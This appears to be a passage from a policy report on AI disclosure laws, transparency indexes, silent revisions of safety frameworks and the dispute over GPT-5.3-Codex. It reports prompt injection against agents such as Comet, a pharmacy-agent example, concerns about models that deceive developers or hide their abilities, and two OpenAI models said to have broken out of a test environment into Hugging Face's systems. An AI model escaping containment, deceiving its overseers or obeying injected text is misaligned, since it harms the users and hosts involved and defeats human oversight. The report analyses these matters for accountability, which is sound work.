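| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
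| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that provide such models in the EU | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Companies have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

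SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule directly addresses the gap between a developer's claims and its actual systems, whereas most of the other duties only require the developer to publish something.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and so can private parties who have lost money because of a missing disclosure. The novelist would struggle to prove that kind of loss, because any loss she has comes from the use of her book, not from the company's failure to disclose it. Even if she won, she could get only an injunction or her money back, so a copyright suit would usually make more sense.

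### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to stop AB 2013. A developer may spend a great deal of money finding data that its rivals lack. xAI argued that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset in xAI's summary, it would "almost certainly acquire that dataset", as SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care* quotes from its filings. Even the size of xAI's datasets would help rivals judge how much data they themselves lacked. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. AB 2013 also covers systems that developers built before they could have known about it, which Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* considers an issue worth watching.

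On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had offered "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" and had not explained what was special about its data. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. At least for OpenAI, that comparison is weaker than it looks, because its summary is so general that it could hardly reveal a secret. A summary detailed enough to help the novelist might well reveal one.

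xAI's other main argument was that the state may not force a company to speak. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, because they help customers choose between products. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. Under the test he thought most suitable, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end, but not a likelihood.

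The specification gap could therefore become a legal problem for California. The state would struggle to show that summaries too vague to help anyone advance a public interest, but requiring enough detail to make them useful would strengthen xAI's trade secret argument. The judge said that further litigation might show that high-level summaries have limited use.

xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side. Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments need considerable freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They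 had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

The judges referred to recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws, including one on climate change that was mixed. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the court treats AI the same way, a law about a company's own datasets may be easier to defend than one that requires it to assess catastrophic risks. This is only an analogy, and the AB 2013 case will not decide whether SB 53 is lawful.

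### Hazards, small companies and lawsuits

Some details would be dangerous to publish, such as test questions about pathogens or successful ways around a model's refusals. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details from the public if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. In their own sample question, they hide the pathogen and the genetic change but show the kind of task and state how difficult it is compared with the rest of the test. Hiding details works less well when the score is the hazard, because criminals could use a very high score to choose a model.

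Disclosure can also burden a company with ten employees more than one with thousands, so a rule meant to restrain the largest developers could protect them from competition. McCaslin and colleagues tried to ask only for information that a company would already have after a rigorous test, and found that a few sentences would satisfy many of their criteria. That limits the work of writing the report, but a small company may still be unable to afford the tests. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by applying most of its requirements only to large developers. AB 2013 does not exempt small developers, and the EU template requires a shorter list of websites from them.

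The risk of lawsuits, which can make vagueness the safer choice, is harder to deal with. A developer that names a collection of pirated books in its summary gives the authors evidence against it. There is still a good argument for disclosure, because the summary only reveals a wrong the developer had already committed and authors should be able to find out about it. But that argument gives the developer no reason to be candid.

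A standard form would help because a vague answer would stand out if every competitor had to answer the same question. Shen and colleagues also want legislators to make one agency responsible, give it enough money, and scale the penalties to the violation.

### Different disclosures for different readers

Most of these objections are to full public disclosure, so the usual compromise is to give each group of readers only what it needs. For the laboratory test, the public could see the score, the number of questions, the human baseline and the result that would have stopped the release. An auditor bound by confidentiality could also see the questions, the prompts and the model's answers. A regulator could see all of this, plus the company's security arrangements and any incidents. The novelist might ask an auditor to search the training data for her book, so the company would not have to publish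 the data or a full list of its sources.

Parts of the law already work this way. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, while their summaries of internal risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Signatories to the EU Code report to the AI Office. Delaney and colleagues would put the information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because an employee planning a theft could use a public version to find the company's weak points.

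The compromise requires the public to trust people whose work it cannot check. If an auditor writes only that the tests were "adequate", readers are no better off than with the developer's own word. The public version should at least state what kind of information the developer withheld, why, who saw it and what they concluded. A regulator also needs staff who can understand what it receives.

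## What published documents leave out

Researchers who cannot inspect an AI system can still read everything its developer has published and count what is missing. Several groups have done this with a fixed checklist, which lets them compare companies and repeat the count later, and they have found large omissions. However, their best-known figure, a fall in average transparency from 58 points to 41, exaggerates how much companies changed.

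### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) produced that figure by scoring 13 companies on 100 items. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that companies build other products on. Of the 100 items, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. A company gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. For example, to get the point for describing a model's abilities, it must list those it deliberately trained for, and "text generation" is no longer enough.

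The team asked 23 companies to complete a report on their flagship model as of May 2025, and seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others from public documents. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer. Two team members scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% of them, well above the roughly half expected by chance, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could object or disclose more.

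| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Points for risks and safeguards in 2025 (out of 10) | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 67–75 | 66 | 6 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 7 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 5 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 7 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | 2 | Index team |
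| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | 0 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 1 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | 0 | Index team |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0 | Index team |

A company's total score is a poor guide to what it discloses about safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored more than twice as high as OpenAI overall, but it got four of the ten points for risks and safeguards while OpenAI got seven. Writer's lead came from items such as computing power, where it got full marks and OpenAI got none.

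### Did companies become less open?

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 items as the first edition in 2023, so its average score of 58 can fairly be compared with the 2023 average of 37. The 2025 average is not comparable in the same way, because Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new items, adapted 36 old ones, often making them stricter, and kept only nine unchanged.

They also scored different companies, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall. The four newcomers averaged less than 22 points, while the nine companies scored in both years averaged 49. Those nine lost only five or six points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset much of the decline elsewhere. Still, seven of the nine scored lower, and Meta lost points in all three parts of the list.

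Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. In its technical report for Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of harmful content it had considered, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

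Companies also became less willing to take part. The project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that 30% of contacted companies agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024.

### The subjects companies avoid

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects. They got 15% of the available points, and eight of the 13 companies got none. They got 25% for how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the effects of their models once in use, but 69% for their rules on acceptable use. Such rules take little effort to publish and help a company defend itself if a customer misuses the product.

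Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies treat their computing power as a competitive secret. This is plausible, but IBM got all 34 points for what went into its model, so disclosure is possible. IBM may have risked less by disclosing. It reported that its model cost $10 million in total, and it sells to businesses that may want assurances about training data before they buy. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

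Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence that their safeguards work. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, a problem known as contamination.

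Small developers seem to leave out different things than large companies do. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face completed the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many of them adapt public models with public data, so they probably have little reason to hide how they trained theirs. Large companies are secretive about training, but both groups often neglect to report a model's weaknesses.

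### Why a model's card does not cover an agent

The omissions are larger for AI agents. Of the 30 agents in the index that the University of Cambridge summarised, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Most of the other agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose cards describe the model, not the product another company built with it.

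Suppose Tern's maker buys its model from a larger developer and turns Tern into an agent that can log in to a pharmacy's system and order repeat prescriptions. The developer has tested how the model answers questions, but not whether Tern waits for the customer's approval before placing an order or what Tern can access with the pharmacy's password. The developer also doesn't know how Tern would respond to prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page instructing it to send the tablets to another address.

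Longer tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step order without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A card that reports 99% accuracy on single questions would be correct but give the pharmacy a false idea of Tern's reliability.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes differences of this kind. ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before steps such as paying, but Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, runs on its own once started. In 2025 security researchers found that hostile web pages could make Comet treat their contents as commands. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet itself. Even if the two agents used the same model, a user could not learn from the model's card which one was safer.

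Sometimes no company can write a complete card. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets its customers build agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and its customers cannot examine the model. HubSpot says that it hired a firm to try to break into the system, but it has not published the method or the results.

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety, testing and social impact. They found nothing for those eight in 135 of 240 cases, or 56%. The proportion was 66% for agents sold to businesses and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information on one. The developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside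 testing. The University of Cambridge counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of them.

These figures cover only what developers published, and some may have run tests without disclosing them. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A developer with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them then, although some developers may have ignored the email.

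### The training data summaries filed in California

OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries under AB 2013, California's training-data law. *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, compares them.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, data from users and paid workers, synthetic data | The same broad categories |
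| Named datasets | None | None |
| How it collects public data | Not stated | A general-purpose web crawler |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some are in the public domain | Others may hold rights to some of the public content; some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | May be present; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | May be present "incidentally"; Anthropic uses it only to teach models language, and trains them to reveal less of it |
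| Aggregate consumer information | May be present; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | May be present; Anthropic does not use it to identify or target anyone |

Anthropic explains more, but mostly about its intentions. Neither summary would help the novelist, because both, like Google's notice, say only that some of the data "may" be protected.

The figures are no more precise. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of "trillions of tokens", which could mean two trillion or two hundred trillion. This may be enough, because the law allows general ranges. Goodwin notes that the law does not define a "high-level summary" and that California has issued no guidance on how much detail one must contain. Outsiders therefore cannot say that these summaries are illegal, even though they are uninformative.

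Goodwin expects other developers to model their filings on these two, in which case the vagueness could become standard practice. A more orderly format does not necessarily help. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, numbers its answers in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). To explain how the data serve the system's purpose, it writes that they further its mission to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", which gives the reader no information about the data.

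### Who has published the EU summary

The EU's form for training data summaries requires more detail, but for months the largest developers did not publish theirs. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported finding no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. It graded five summaries from other developers. The one for Apertus, from the Swiss AI project, got top marks, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

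Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. This is convincing about the work involved but less so about legal risk, since a team that trained its model on openly licensed data can name its sources without risking a lawsuit.

The March finding no longer holds for OpenAI or Anthropic. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, just before the European Commission could start imposing fines. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. Anthropic has published the form for Claude Opus 5.

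Blankvoort and colleagues had suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. OpenAI's dates fit that explanation, although slow but well-meaning companies also finish their paperwork when they face a deadline. Either way, the prospect of fines seems to have had more effect than the legal duty alone.

Wan and colleagues scored models that were flagships in May 2025, so most of those then available in Europe, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, should qualify for the August 2027 deadline for older models. GPT-5.2 and the newer models came out too late to qualify.

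OpenAI states that its data disclosures for Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This saves the company from completing new disclosures for every small update. But if OpenAI later trains Astra on a new kind of data, the disclosures will be out of date until the company revises them.

### What a checklist rewards

Scorers with a checklist can establish that a company answered a question, but usually not that the answer is true. IBM, for example, reported that its model cost $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and later refinement. An auditor with access to IBM's accounts could check these unusually specific figures. The scorers gave IBM the point without such an audit, so they would also have given it for plausible but false figures.

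A company can get a point for energy use without disclosing how much energy it used. If it trains its model on rented computers and does not know the figure, it can say so and name the supplier. Wan and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since readers learn whom to ask. But two companies with the same score on energy use may have disclosed very different amounts of information.

Companies can also tailor their answers to the checklist. In 2025 the team gave them a sample answer for each item for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. This isn't improper, because the team wanted answers that were complete and easy to compare, but it means part of IBM's lead over a company like Anthropic reflects how carefully IBM completed the form.

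Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the team wrote. They could disclose facts that no search would have found, such as how they organise their staff. They may also be more open in general, since they scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six items that depend on something already public, such as a change log. Effort also made a difference later, when scores rose by nearly ten points on average after companies saw and discussed their first results.

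Some of the missing information was already public. When the researchers wrote reports for the six companies that had not written their own, they also had an AI agent search the same kinds of documents. On an average of 13 items per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked, and on an average of eight it missed material they had found. It also returned irrelevant passages, so people had to check its work. Experts who spent weeks looking missed this much, so an ordinary customer would probably find far less.

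Checklists can still lead companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures, some of them in response to the index's questions. Once a company has described its measures, an auditor can check specific claims.

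The greatest weakness of disclosure checklists is that a false statement can score as well as a true one. If a checklist measured only whether a developer had disclosed its use of benchmark data, Anthropic's mistaken statement about Claude Opus 4.5 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would have earned the same point as its correction.

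## Changes to safety commitments and failures to keep them

A checklist scores a document as it stands on one day, but developers keep revising their safety frameworks. A company could earn credit for a promise and drop it a month later. Few readers would compare the two versions line by line, and most would rely on the company's own explanation of the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those explanations leave out.

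Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and the changelogs and blog posts explaining their revisions. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

### How to count a silent change

Zhu counts any statement that binds the company to a practice as a commitment, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as additions. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company (as when "may"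 replaces "will"), what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Renumbering a section is not material.

Zhu then classified each change by what a reader could learn from the company's explanation alone. A change is announced if the explanation shows that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the explanation shows that the commitment, or the group it belongs to, changed, but not how. It is silent if the explanation does not mention even the group. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu codes the change as partially announced because "adjusting" could mean more often or less often.

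The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's explanation does not identify. If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, then:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28 fully, 31 partially and 27 not at all. The unannounced changes were therefore 31% of the total, or 67% if partially announced changes are included.

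Anthropic explained at length that it had given up its promise to unilaterally pause training if its protections were not ready. It announced a new schedule of risk reports, but did not mention that it had dropped a rule requiring a full assessment after, for instance, a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It also did not mention removing a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

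### What companies changed and what they announced

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
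| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No explanation | No explanation | No explanation | None | None |

Across the eight revisions that companies explained, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The difference comes from about a third of all changes, for which a reader would know roughly where to look but not what had changed. xAI has no rate because Zhu found no explanation for any of its four revisions, so a ranking based on this measure would omit the company that explained least.

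Longer explanations were not noticeably better. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, while Google DeepMind had the lowest strict rate with a changelog of 358 words. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, counting xAI's, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new version refers only to "historical rates", which leaves outsiders no number to check.

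The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. With the new commitments included, the share falls to about 48%. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it loosens a commitment in one respect and tightens it in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

Companies seem to mention the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they are less likely to make clear that they have loosened a requirement than that they have tightened one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the evidence for a difference on the strict measure is limited, because some revisions contained only two or four strengthenings.

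Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide changes. An employee writing a changelog may list the changes the team set out to make and overlook the rest. That would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they omit weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Employees may also be more likely to mention a new safeguard than a relaxed deadline because they are prouder of it.

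### How reliable the rates are

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and repeated it, and Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed almost completely with Zhu about which changes were material. Agreement about whether the company had announced a change was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

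This matters more for the lenient rate, which was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and 30% afterward, than for the strict rate, which went from 67% to 64%. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes behind the pooled rates. Zhu has released the texts and the coding instructions, so human coders could repeat the work.

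Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers Zhu's strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, because a section counts as announced if any one of its changes was announced. Nobody has measured the rate in another industry, so it is unclear whether AI companies explain their revisions worse than banks or drug makers do.

### Why a marked-up text helps

Anthropic has published redlines, copies that mark every deletion and insertion, for five of its eight revisions. A redline therefore does not depend on what an employee remembers or chooses to mention. Zhu tested this on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and identified another only by its general area.

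Readers of a redline must still work out which changes matter and in what direction. Six of the 15 marked passages in that revision were editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five material changes anywhere. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision and the one readers most needed help with, perhaps because a redline of a complete rewrite might mark nearly every line.

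Zhu would require developers to list each material change and its direction. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already require companies to explain revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy both. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign of improvement.

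Keeping old versions available is at least as important as publishing a redline, because anyone who has both versions can make a redline with ordinary software. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers cannot check its published list of changes. In early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered text under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Someone who had already downloaded "version 1.1" would have had no reason to download it again.

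### Promises to governments

A company can also leave a promise unchanged and fail to keep it. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from these commitments, based on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had joined ten months after most of the others, scored lowest with 13%.

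A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had committed to publishing information under only one of the eight headings. They also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.) Some of the 11 companies that had published nothing on this may still protect their models well.

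High scores can mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A missing document is much closer to a breach of the public reporting commitment than of the other commitments, because companies promised to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

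The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which tests AI models. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also include IBM, which had the highest score in the transparency index. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM as having summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

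The frameworks were due by a second summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Seven of the twelve in Zhu's collection are dated between 3 and 17 February, and OpenAI's EU data summaries similarly appeared just before fines became possible, so deadlines seem at least to get documents published.

The companies had promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had both just published frameworks. The signatories had also promised to explain changes of approach through public updates, as recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Unless Zhu missed an explanation, xAI's four unexplained revisions broke that promise.

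Whether companies follow their frameworks is much harder to establish, partly because the frameworks commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so a company that never pauses has not broken its commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that there are no standardised external audits of compliance.

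### Missing and late reports

Outsiders can at least see whether a company released a report with a model. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had published a framework.

Companies can also publish reports long after release. OpenAI published its EU training data summary for GPT-5.2 on 30 July 2026, but customers had been using the model since early February at the latest. A pharmacy choosing a chatbot in February can't use a report published in July, however accurate, and by then it may have built its website around the product.

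### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The most serious public allegation that a company broke its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. It therefore applied safeguards as a precaution.

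OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards aimed at users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's published framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so violating the framework could also be illegal.

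*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied both. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified it before releasing the model.

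That objection has some merit. OpenAI had published the wording in April 2025, and Zhu's collection, which includes documents dated as late as July 2026, contains no newer version of the framework. If the system card changed what the framework required, Zhu's method would not detect the change, because it compares only successive versions of the framework.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and expert judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out the cyber capability, but left out the others because its tests had not demonstrated autonomy. The framework may allow this, but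 the second decision is hard to describe as precautionary. In the system card, OpenAI also credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", which is not conclusive but makes its position harder to accept without better tests.

Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework under SB 53. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* and mentioned no official finding.

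By then two newer OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Some experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed based on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

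Johnston also asked where the safeguards from the February dispute were now, since these models had reportedly operated on their own for days. The models' behaviour does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same five months earlier. But if OpenAI had left those safeguards out again, it could no longer justify that by saying its models lacked long-range autonomy.

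## What happens when outsiders repeat the reported tests

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its own safety framework, but they can check many of its test scores by rerunning the tests. They often get similar results. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared companies' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results and found no statistically significant difference for any of the leading models it checked. The sample was selective, and such a comparison can miss a difference of a few points, but the finding is evidence against the idea that companies invent their scores.

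When a retest gives a different score, the company may have run the test under conditions that favored the model or published the best of many attempts. A matching score can also mislead if the model had seen the answers or the test was faulty. In tests for dangerous abilities, the error is often a score that is too low, because a model looks safer than it is when testers don't try hard enough to draw out those abilities.

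### The software around the model

ARC Prize, the foundation that created the ARC-AGI-3 test, has published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The test is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. The score depends partly on how many moves the model needs compared with human players, so 62.7% is not the share of games it solved.

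The main difference between the harnesses is memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

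ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it does not publish.

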